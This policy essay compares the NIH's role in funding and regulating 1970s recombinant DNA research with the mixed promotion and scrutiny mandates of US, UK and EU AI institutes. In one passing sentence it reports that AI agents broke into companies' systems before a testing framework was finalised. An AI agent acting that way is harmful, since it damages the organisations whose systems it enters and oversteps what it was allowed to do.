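# NIH as Both Promoter and Regulator of Recombinant DNA Research, and What the Critique Means for AI Institutes

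## How did a research funder come to write and keep the safety rules?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, runs its own laboratories and pays, through grants, for much of the biology research at American universities. In the 1970s it also wrote and ran the safety rules for recombinant DNA (rDNA) research, a new field of which it was the main funder. Critics said one agency could not both fund and regulate the same research well. The same doubt now applies to government institutes meant both to advance artificial intelligence and to look for its dangers.

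Congress had not given NIH a mandate to regulate recombinant DNA research. NIH took on the job because scientists asked it to, and kept it because Congress never passed a law giving the job to anyone else.

### What scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In a typical 1970s experiment, a researcher used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. Some enzymes leave "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut the same way, so the researcher could insert a fragment from a toad or a virus. The researcher then put the ring back into a bacterium, where it multiplied with the foreign fragment in it. The bacterium was usually K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

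The worry began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his group thought of putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that SV40 makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells and that *E. coli* grows in people. Berg put that step off indefinitely. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in July 1975, tells this story in his essay *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

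According to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), the list of worries had grown to eleven by 1973. Bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics by picking up the genes researchers used as markers. K-12, a weak strain of *E. coli* that most biologists thought could not survive outside a laboratory, might pass its new genes to hardier strains before it died. Bacteria making an animal protein might provoke the immune system into attacking the gut's ordinary *E. coli* as well.

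These concerns were not based on any accident. Experience with SV40 was even somewhat reassuring, because the virus had contaminated early polio vaccine given to millions of people, and nobody had found a rise in cancer. But many of the people doing the new experiments were biochemists with little training in handling germs, and laboratory workers still transferred cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a plug of cotton between the liquid and the mouth.

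### The pause and Asilomar

In June 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that DNA could now be cut and joined, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

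The letter also asked the director of NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. So the scientists who would have to follow the rules chose their own funder to write them. Peterson notes that researchers much preferred NIH to agencies with real regulatory powers, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The letter's last request was for an international meeting. About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, gathered at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. NIH was the main sponsor, and Berg drew up the final guest list. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone. The participants never formally discussed the open letter. On the third evening, a law professor remarked that the Secretary of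 Labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. By Fredrickson's account, this remark alarmed the scientists and united them.

The idea of grading experiments by estimated risk and matching the precautions to the grade made agreement possible. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, also pressed for breeding bacteria and viruses too weak to live outside the laboratory. On the last morning the participants voted to resume most work under safeguards and to put off some experiments for the time being. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

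### The committee that wrote the rules

NIH had already set up its committee, in October 1974. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC, met for the first time the day after Asilomar closed and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science, was in the chair. (The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* names Fredrickson as first chairman, but he had not yet become director.)

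The committee's first twelve members all came from biology or medicine. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), a hostile article by two members of Science for the People, says that NIH selected them and that most were already using rDNA techniques or planning to. It gives no count, but the roster partly supports the claim. David Hogness had signed the 1974 letter, and Roy Curtiss had announced that year that he was stopping plasmid experiments of the kind it covered. Waclaw Szybalski had strongly opposed the Asilomar statement and voted against it. By July 1976 the committee had fourteen members, and one of them, Emmette Redford, a professor of public affairs in Texas, came from outside the sciences.

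The RAC was a committee of insiders, but it still had trouble writing the rules. Its first full draft, in the summer of 1975, started from the work of a subcommittee under Hogness, and many biologists thought it weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. Berg objected, and 48 scientists at a Cold Spring Harbor meeting signed a protest. The RAC then appointed a second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter, and in December voted item by item on three rival versions. Fredrickson took the result to another panel, which included lawyers, ethicists and a consumer advocate, before he issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) told the press.

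### One experiment under the 1976 Guidelines

Suppose that early in 1977 a university biologist wants to find a particular chicken gene. She plans to cut up all of the bird's DNA and put the unsorted fragments into *E. coli*, which is called a "shotgun" experiment. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the steps she would have faced. Maxine Singer, who wrote it, was an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar.

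First she checks the list of banned experiments. NIH had ruled out:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or from cancer viruses of moderate risk
- deliberately cloning genes for powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, where this could spoil a treatment
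- growing more than ten litres of culture if the DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC granted an exception.

None of the six applies to her chicken experiment. Next she looks up the precautions, which are graded on two scales. P1 to P4 describe the laboratory. P1 is ordinary good practice, P3 requires safety cabinets and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building, and P4 is an isolated facility, of which the country had very few. EK1 to EK3 describe the bacterium and its plasmid or virus. EK1 is standard K-12. EK2 is a weakened version that has failed to survive under ordinary conditions simulated in the laboratory, and EK3 is one for which animal tests have confirmed that result.

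| Source of DNA in a shotgun experiment | Required precautions |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

The reasoning was that DNA from our near relatives is more likely to work in human cells and to carry viruses that infect us. A researcher working with chicken DNA needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system. NIH's director had to certify every EK2 system on the RAC's advice, and by January 1977 he had approved only three combinations, two of which used the same strain, χ1776. No EK3 system existed yet, so work with adult primate DNA required a P4 laboratory.

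The biologist then classifies her own experiment. In her grant application, she must estimate the hazard and propose precautions. Her university must have a local biosafety committee to inspect the rooms and equipment and certify that they meet the required level. An NIH study section, a panel of scientists, judges whether the project deserves money and also reviews her hazard estimate, so the main outside check on her view of the risks is part of the funding decision. If she and the panel cannot agree, the question goes to the RAC or to NIH's Office of Recombinant DNA Activities.

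Once work starts, she has to train her staff, plan for accidents, and report any accident or serious illness. The rules loosen as she learns more. When she has isolated a bacterial colony carrying one well-studied fragment and has good evidence that the fragment holds no harmful genes, she can drop to P2 and EK1 containment.

NIH's only power over a university biologist who broke the rules was to take away her grant, but this was a strong threat because few university biologists could work without federal money. LeRoy Walters, who served on the RAC, makes this point in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He also describes the case of Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 used rDNA without permission to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease. An NIH inquiry found that Cline had broken the Guidelines and the rules on human subjects, and Fredrickson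 imposed penalties that affected his existing NIH grants and, for three years, his chances of getting new ones.

### Why companies were not bound

NIH had no statutory authority to regulate anyone, and lawyers at its parent, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), warned that it could not issue "rules" in the legal sense. The Guidelines were in effect conditions on its grants, which NIH could threaten to withhold. Other federal agencies that funded rDNA work, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, attached the same conditions to their funding. Private firms without grants were free to ignore the Guidelines, but Johnson (1982) reported to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most chose to comply.

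Later HEW partly solved the problem. According to Peterson, its secretary, Joseph Califano, told the FDA to announce that it would approve products made with rDNA only if their makers had followed the Guidelines. This gave drug companies a reason to comply, but it relied on the FDA's legal power. Bloomfield's *The Republic of Science Grants*, a draft law article from 2025, describes NIH as still governing the safety of most biological research through its grants, without a mandate from Congress.

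### How NIH kept the job

Fredrickson wanted NIH to stay in charge. In his memoir he calls himself the federal officer responsible for both protecting the public and furthering the research, and he presents the two as one task, winning society's acceptance of the technology while keeping the science moving. He also had practical reasons. NIH knew more about rDNA than any other agency. Guidelines were easier to revise than laws, which mattered when nobody yet knew how large the risks were, and scientists would accept them more readily. The National Library of Medicine adds that he feared conflicting local restrictions. He had reason to, because in the summer of 1976 (the Library's account puts it a year later) the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plans and halted the riskier work there for several months.

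NIH first persuaded President Ford to create an interagency committee on rDNA research, with NIH's director, Fredrickson, as chair. The committee's lawyers reviewed four existing statutes, including those on workplace safety and toxic substances, and concluded that no combination of them would clearly cover all rDNA work. The committee therefore asked for a new law. In Senate testimony that April, Fredrickson (1977, *Summary Statement*) reported the committee's view that HEW, NIH's parent department, should do the regulating. But the committee also wanted the government to license laboratories and register projects, which would have bound the companies that the Guidelines could not bind.

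Congress took up the idea but could not agree on it, and members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. The most serious threat to NIH's position was S. 1217, sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy, which grew out of the interagency committee's proposals but differed greatly from them. The bill would have replaced a committee that had one outsider with an eleven-member National Recombinant DNA Regulation Commission, appointed by the President. According to Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, six of the eleven had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research.

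A Senate bill, S. 1217, got through committee in July 1977, and a House bill, H.R. 11192, got through in spring 1978, but neither reached the floor. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required companies and others not covered by the Guidelines to notify HEW of their work, also failed to pass.

Peterson attributes the failure partly to divisions in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists who wanted to keep the subject with NIH. Hogness (1977), still a member of the RAC, wrote to Stetten that January, arguing against a federal law and for the Guidelines. In June most of the molecular biologists at a conference said that earlier warnings, including some of their own, had been exaggerated. Some scientists, though, had come to accept a federal law because it might overrule towns like Cambridge.

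Congress had recently dealt with a similar problem by splitting an agency in two. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until a law of October 1974, the same month in which NIH set up the RAC, gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. NIH's critics cited this precedent. In 1977 Park and Thacher criticized a House bill that would have put HEW, which ran NIH, in charge of rules and licences. They wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission had been unable to do both jobs and that HEW would have the same conflict of interest. The comparison therefore applied to some of the proposed laws as well as to the Guidelines. Kennedy's proposed commission was closer to the separate regulator that Congress had created for nuclear power.

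## What was the charge against NIH, and does the record bear it out?

The critics who compared NIH to the Atomic Energy Commission objected to one agency being both promoter and regulator. Other critics had different complaints, which later accounts have confused with this one. The National Library of Medicine, for example, credits Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, with calling NIH's position an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Chargaff attacked NIH in a 1976 letter to *Science*, but he did not make that argument there.

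*Heraclitean Fire* (Chargaff, 1978) reprints the letter. In it, Chargaff complained that the committees behind the guidelines consisted "exclusively, or almost exclusively, of advocates" of the research. He thought the question was more about ethics than public health, because nobody can call back a new form of life, and that NIH was "not equipped" to decide it. He wanted Congress to ban the use of bacteria that live in people, and he wanted a new authority, representative of the whole population, to "support and license research" on safer organisms. That authority would have had both of NIH's jobs, but Chargaff mainly wanted different people to do them.

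Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote *Genetic Alchemy*, a history of the controversy, objected to scientists regulating themselves. He sat on the citizens' board that Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up in 1976 to advise on Harvard's plans. The board, whose members included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians and an engineer, heard 75 hours of testimony and let the research go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH's. In comments printed alongside Park and Thacher's article, Krimsky called the board's report a statement against "elitism and self-regulation". He added that the NIH Guidelines dealt mainly with the short-term risk of spreading organisms. The board wanted a national registry of rDNA researchers to help trace illnesses that took years to appear.

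Park and Thacher made the conflict-of-interest charge outright. Their article, together with Chargaff's and Krimsky's complaints and later histories, suggests five mechanisms by which a funder's oversight could go wrong:

1. NIH damages its own research programme when it punishes a grantee.
2. The overseers come from the field they oversee.
3. NIH narrows a broad public question to one about laboratory accidents.
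4. NIH keeps stricter overseers out.
5. NIH's reach ends where its money ends.

### How NIH could answer

When NIH withdrew a grant, it stopped research it had chosen to pay for. Martin Cline's case shows that NIH sometimes punished grantees anyway, and it still does. According to Bloomfield, NIH has removed about 170 lead researchers from grants since 2018 in cases of alleged harassment or discrimination.

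But a penalty is useful only if the agency hears about the offence. NIH asks universities to investigate harassment complaints, and in the 1970s it left most laboratory inspections to them too. Under the 1976 Guidelines, it promised to visit only the laboratories with the highest level of containment. Park and Thacher cite a magazine article about one laboratory where people reportedly often ignored the rules.

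The overseers did come from the field. Bloomfield counts three members of the first RAC who were working with rDNA. Park and Thacher's higher estimate also included members who were only planning such work. Stetten, the RAC's chairman, chose the members with help from NIH's grants staff. At Asilomar he had said, "The fewer regulations we have to live by the better off we are." Sidney Udenfriend, a committee member who ran a drug company's research institute, warned of "brush fires" if communities helped decide on biological hazards.

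NIH answered that the work needed experts. Few people outside biology could have judged whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* would survive in the gut. This was a good reason to have biologists on the committee, but not to fill it almost entirely with them.

The complaint that the question was narrowed also accurately describes what happened. Bloomfield, drawing partly on the historian Susan Wright, says that Asilomar's organisers focused on accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. NIH then took up how to protect laboratory staff and stop organisms escaping, which was the question it was best equipped to answer. NIH could point out that the RAC met in public and that it published thousands of pages of its records, but this openness did not put biological weapons or human genetic engineering on the agenda.

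I doubt that funding explains the narrowing, though.

The Cambridge city council had no rDNA programme to protect, yet it also told its citizens' board to consider only public health and safety. The board wrote in its report that the larger philosophical questions went beyond its task.

There is better evidence that NIH kept other overseers out. Bloomfield describes how Fredrickson used his chairmanship of the interagency committee to keep the subject under NIH's control while the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency were considering their own rules. He also rallied scientists against the bills in Congress. In his memoir he calls biologists his "scientific constituents". NIH had done something similar with research on human subjects. In 1966 its parent department, at NIH's suggestion, began requiring grantees to have such studies reviewed by committees of the researchers'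 colleagues. When Congress legislated in 1974, it adopted that model instead of a central regulator, partly because NIH lobbied for it.

NIH's best defence here was its speed. It issued full Guidelines sixteen months after Asilomar, without waiting for a statute or going through formal rulemaking. Wright also found that not all the scientists who lobbied against the bills were acting for NIH.

In 1977 an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union told a National Academy of Sciences forum that the Guidelines were ludicrous as protection for workers in industry. NIH has since extended its reach considerably. A university that takes NIH money for genetic research must now apply the Guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever pays for it. In 1980 companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily sending the RAC their plans for large-scale production.

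### The breach in San Francisco

In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned the rat insulin gene in bacteria. He used a plasmid that the RAC had provisionally approved in January but that Fredrickson had not yet certified. Ullrich and his colleagues learned on 1 March that this broke the Guidelines. His department chairman, William Rutter, discussed the problem with Stetten, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that Fredrickson certified in April. UCSF announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt. The university's biosafety committee did not hear about that attempt for months.

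Fredrickson found out only when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called NIH. But Rutter had already telephoned Fredrickson's deputy, Stetten, in March, and Stetten did not remember the call until October. The NIH office that administered the Guidelines had a director and a staff of one, and it usually kept no record of telephone calls. So NIH had received a warning but had no reliable way to record or act on it.

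A second UCSF case came up that autumn. Herbert Boyer's group had made *E. coli* produce somatostatin, a small hormone, without sending NIH the usual memorandum about the experiment, because Genentech had paid for it by contract. In this case, NIH's oversight did not extend to work it hadn't funded, even inside a university that depended on its grants.

In November a Senate subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III questioned Fredrickson, Rutter and Boyer about what had happened. Soon afterwards a National Academy of Sciences committee nearly demanded a full NIH inquiry into UCSF. Fredrickson urged it not to. He feared that Senator Kennedy's staff would use the demand to attack NIH and the voluntary system, and he preferred to tighten the next version of the Guidelines.

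The breach hurt nobody, and a separate regulator with two employees might have missed it too. Fredrickson's reaction is more damaging to NIH than the missed telephone call. He discouraged a public demand for an inquiry because it could have helped supporters of legislation. He seems to have cared more about keeping control of the rules than about protecting UCSF's research, though both aims gave him reason to discourage an inquiry.

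### New members and looser rules

In 1978 Califano, the HEW secretary, asked for lay members on the RAC, including a lay chairman. Fredrickson agreed reluctantly, because he feared that lay members would not understand the science. The National Library of Medicine says he stopped worrying about this when he saw how well the committee worked under Ray Thornton, a former congressman. LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, says people came to see the RAC as broadly representative of public opinion.

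NIH could therefore fix much of the membership problem while keeping both roles, but it needed pressure from higher officials to do so.

Revised Guidelines that took effect in January 1979 lowered the precautions for many experiments with *E. coli*, set out a procedure for future changes, and gave researchers' own institutions more responsibility for interpreting and enforcing the rules. According to the National Library of Medicine, the precautions were lowered because no such experiment had caused harm. Scientists had also studied the risks more closely by then, including at a joint American and European workshop on viral DNA in January 1978.

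No rDNA experiment has accidentally started an epidemic in the decades since, which offers some support for the view that NIH made these changes because of what it had learned, not out of bias. But that outcome cannot show how good the evidence was in 1979, and it is weak evidence about the slow illnesses that worried the Cambridge board. The three changes also need separate explanations. Reassuring evidence about *E. coli* is a reason to allow simpler laboratories, but a weaker reason to give universities more responsibility for enforcement little more than a year after UCSF had kept information from its own biosafety committee.

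NIH's claim that guidelines were easier to revise than laws also looks doubtful for 1976 to 1978. Walters thinks the biggest problem in those years was that the first Guidelines had no clear process for revision, so any proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. The 1979 version corrected this.

### Britain had a different committee

If NIH's two jobs caused the loosening, a country that organised its oversight differently should have kept stricter rules. Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) had a different institutional home from the RAC, and its members included trade unionists representing laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. After that, pressure to deregulate and fear of losing ground to foreign competitors overcame the unions' reservations, and the two policies converged again. By the early 1980s both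 countries had removed most of their controls. Walters notes that several other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time.

This suggests that the dual role was not necessary for the loosening. Union members may have slowed the loosening in Britain for a couple of years, which would make the choice of members more important than the choice of agency. However, the comparison is imperfect because the British government also wanted a biotechnology industry, whichever body advised it.

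Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that both countries settled the issue through "the exertion of social interests" and not by solving the technical problems. The interests she names are those of national governments, transnational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public. Her earlier book, *Molecular Politics*, traces NIH's revisions from the first proposals in 1977 to their release in December 1978, and includes the position of private industry. In her view, considerable scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so the evidence alone could not have determined the policy.

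Her account fits the timing, since the commercial promise of rDNA was growing just as the rules weakened. But reassuring experience was accumulating in the same years, and scientists in both countries could read the same results. Either shared evidence or shared commercial pressure would lead both countries to loosen their rules, even if the funder and the regulator were separate agencies.

### The complaint that NIH was too strict

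Many scientists thought NIH was instead biased toward strictness. In *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules*, Takeshita quotes Charles Thomas, a Harvard biochemist and RAC member, calling the guidelines "excessively cautious". By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped start the debate, was complaining that NIH relaxed the rules too slowly and that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Henry Miller, a physician who worked on biotechnology at the FDA, has argued for decades that NIH regulated too much because it singled out a technique instead of dangerous organisms.

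In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to abolish the RAC and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and Thornton relaxed the rules further but rejected the proposals, which a fully captured agency would have accepted. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most, and he thinks the caution was at least partly justified.

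However, NIH may have been strict in large part because outsiders were threatening to take over regulation. Stetten appointed a second subcommittee in 1975 to write more cautious guidelines, partly because of an implied threat that Congress would step in. Walters suggests that Califano and members of Congress who wanted a new regulator may also have slowed the later loosening. NIH then relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s, after the bills had failed. More reassuring evidence had also come in by then, so the timing only suggests that outside pressure mattered.

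### What became of the arrangement

By about 1982 the RAC had largely finished its original task, and local institutions handled most of what was left. The RAC moved on to human gene therapy. In 1990 NIH's own researchers carried out the first authorised experiment to transfer genes into people, so NIH was now overseeing its own staff as well as its grantees. It still had one advantage over a conventional regulator, because the RAC reviewed gene therapy proposals in public while the FDA reviewed them in private.

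In the mid-1990s Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, tried to abolish the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. It survived, but according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, it went from approving experiments to giving advice. It later received 50 to 100 proposals a year and selected about a fifth of them for public discussion. *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond 2020) reports that NIH formally replaced it in December 2019. Its successor, NExTRAC, spent its last two years on ways to involve communities in NIH-funded research. According to another report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, NExTRAC's members presented their plan to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who praised it. The members learned that this meeting would be their last.

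The Guidelines outlasted both committees. In 2022, more than 2,700 local biosafety committees were registered with NIH. Congress has separated funding from oversight only for a small group of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. It began assigning oversight of these to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture in the mid-1990s. Even those agencies tell laboratories to use the NIH Guidelines when writing their safety plans.

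Walters admired the arrangement but saw good theoretical arguments for separating the two jobs in future. He suggested that committees like the RAC could report to a cabinet secretary or an independent agency. Bloomfield goes further. He thinks NIH is good at choosing research and writing safety rules, but poor at enforcing them. In his outline for the unwritten part of his article, he blames the poor enforcement on conflicts of interest, a lack of resources and NIH's inability to stand up to grantees, and says that site visits for biosafety are extremely rare. He would give oversight to a more enforcement-minded agency when mistakes are hard to spot or could be disastrous, and thinks biosafety probably qualifies. But he would not turn NIH into an ordinary regulator, because its closeness to scientists also makes it a good funder.

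In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which generally means experiments that make a pathogen better at infecting or killing. Bloomfield points out that the order was also meant to govern pathogen research that receives no federal money, by using the influence of NIH's $48 billion budget.

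## What are AI institutes told to do?

NIH funded research and later took on the job of judging its dangers. The American AI institute changed in the opposite direction. It was set up in 2023 to study the risks of AI, and in 2025 the Trump administration gave it work on behalf of industry. Britain's institute mostly scrutinises AI, but it belongs to a ministry that promotes AI. The European Union's AI Office has had the jobs of promoting and scrutinising AI from the start, and it is the only one of the three with legal powers over companies.

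All three run or commission evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, mostly pay for their own research, so no AI institute has the power over them that NIH had over its grantees as their funder.

### One American institute, three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists the institute's original tasks, nearly all of which were forms of scrutiny. They included setting standards for testing models, finding ways to reduce risks, authenticating AI-generated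 content, reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy.

Even then, officials also talked about national advantage. In November 2024 the institute set up TRAINS, a taskforce of government experts, to test models for dangers to national security. NIH was one of its first members. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, officials presented the work as a way to keep America's lead in AI as well as to manage risks.

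In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) has "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. CIO Dive, a trade publication, quotes Lutnick as complaining of "censorship and regulations" and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had no power to limit anyone, because companies followed its standards voluntarily.

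The institute's third name came from the White House. At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, on their websites and in their reports and official correspondence. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

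### What CAISSI's mandate contains

The latest renaming left the mandate almost unchanged. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks, in the same order, as the June 2025 list reproduced by SSTI, a non-profit concerned with technology and economic development. The new list replaces "AI" with "SI" and is slightly vaguer about which parts of NIST will help.

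Both versions make the institute industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The six tasks then mix scrutiny with promotion:

- CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for capabilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. This is scrutiny.
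- It looks for security flaws, back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. This is scrutiny too, but of America's competitors.
- It works with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations, which is mostly scrutiny.
- It writes guidelines for making systems more secure and helps industry develop voluntary standards. This can make products safer and also easier to sell.
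- It compares American systems with foreign ones and tracks international competition. The results could warn of a dangerous capability or simply show who is ahead.
- It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and it works for American "dominance" of international standards. This is promotion.

People disagreed about how much had changed in 2025. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and competitiveness. Carvao's description fits the mandate as a whole better. Carson was right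 that the testing survived, but the work on discrimination, privacy and AI-generated content disappeared from the list, and opposing foreign regulation was new.

Some of CAISI's later projects were promotional. In February 2026 it launched a programme on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists the programme's aims as wide adoption of agents, standards led by industry and American dominance "at the technological frontier". The programme includes research on agent security, but presents security partly as a way to win users' trust. CAISI also planned meetings with companies about what was stopping them from adopting AI.

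### What the developers agreed to

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

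NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. Government staff can test a model before and after its release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model could do if someone bypassed them. By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. If testers find a problem, any improvement to the product is voluntary.

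In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that kept testing voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asked developers for a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order also called for a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or government clearance for releasing a model.

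*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration finalised the testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. As of 10 September, the administration had still not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

At the end of that month, technology executives signed another commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". They promised internal controls and outside audits, but TechSpot found no penalty for breaking the promise. Companies could apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

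### CAISSI's money, its superiors and two bills

CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's. CAISSI lacked a permanent director in November 2026. The government had hired one in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in.

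CAISSI formally answers to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, through NIST, but the White House has become more involved. In October, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the institute. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

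A Commerce Secretary could create, rename and redirect the institute because no statute fixed its mission. Two bills introduced in 2026 would change that.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the centre the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the bill, S. 3952, on 26 February with one other Republican and two Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would give the centre seventeen functions but no new enforcement authority. Some functions involve scrutinising AI, such as supporting attempts to break AI systems in tests, and the bill would also revive the 2023 work on identifying AI-generated content. Others involve promoting AI, such as finding techniques "to promote the development of artificial intelligence"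 and listing the occupations that most need training for its spread.

H.R. 9363 combines the two jobs more openly. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft of 22 June, would have a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" both measure risks and support American leadership in AI. It would authorise $20 million a year, double the present budget, but the centre's legal basis would expire after five years. The director could bypass the centre's superiors and send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

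The House draft also limits what the government could do with what it learned. The director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Information a company shared could not become public without its consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. A developer could therefore show the centre a dangerous model without giving any regulator evidence to act on. This would encourage developers to cooperate but make their cooperation less useful to the public.

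Neither bill seems to have taken effect by November, since the institute had neither bill's name for it and still had its old budget.

### Britain keeps the examiner inside the promoting ministry

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The government told the institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, research AI safety, and share information with policymakers, companies and other countries. It also said that the institute was not a regulator.

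None of those functions is to promote AI. But the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also does a lot to promote it. In January 2025 the government adopted an "AI Opportunities Action Plan" for building data centres, spreading AI through public services and supporting British AI companies, and much of the work fell to this department. The minister in charge of the institute therefore also wants developers to invest in Britain.

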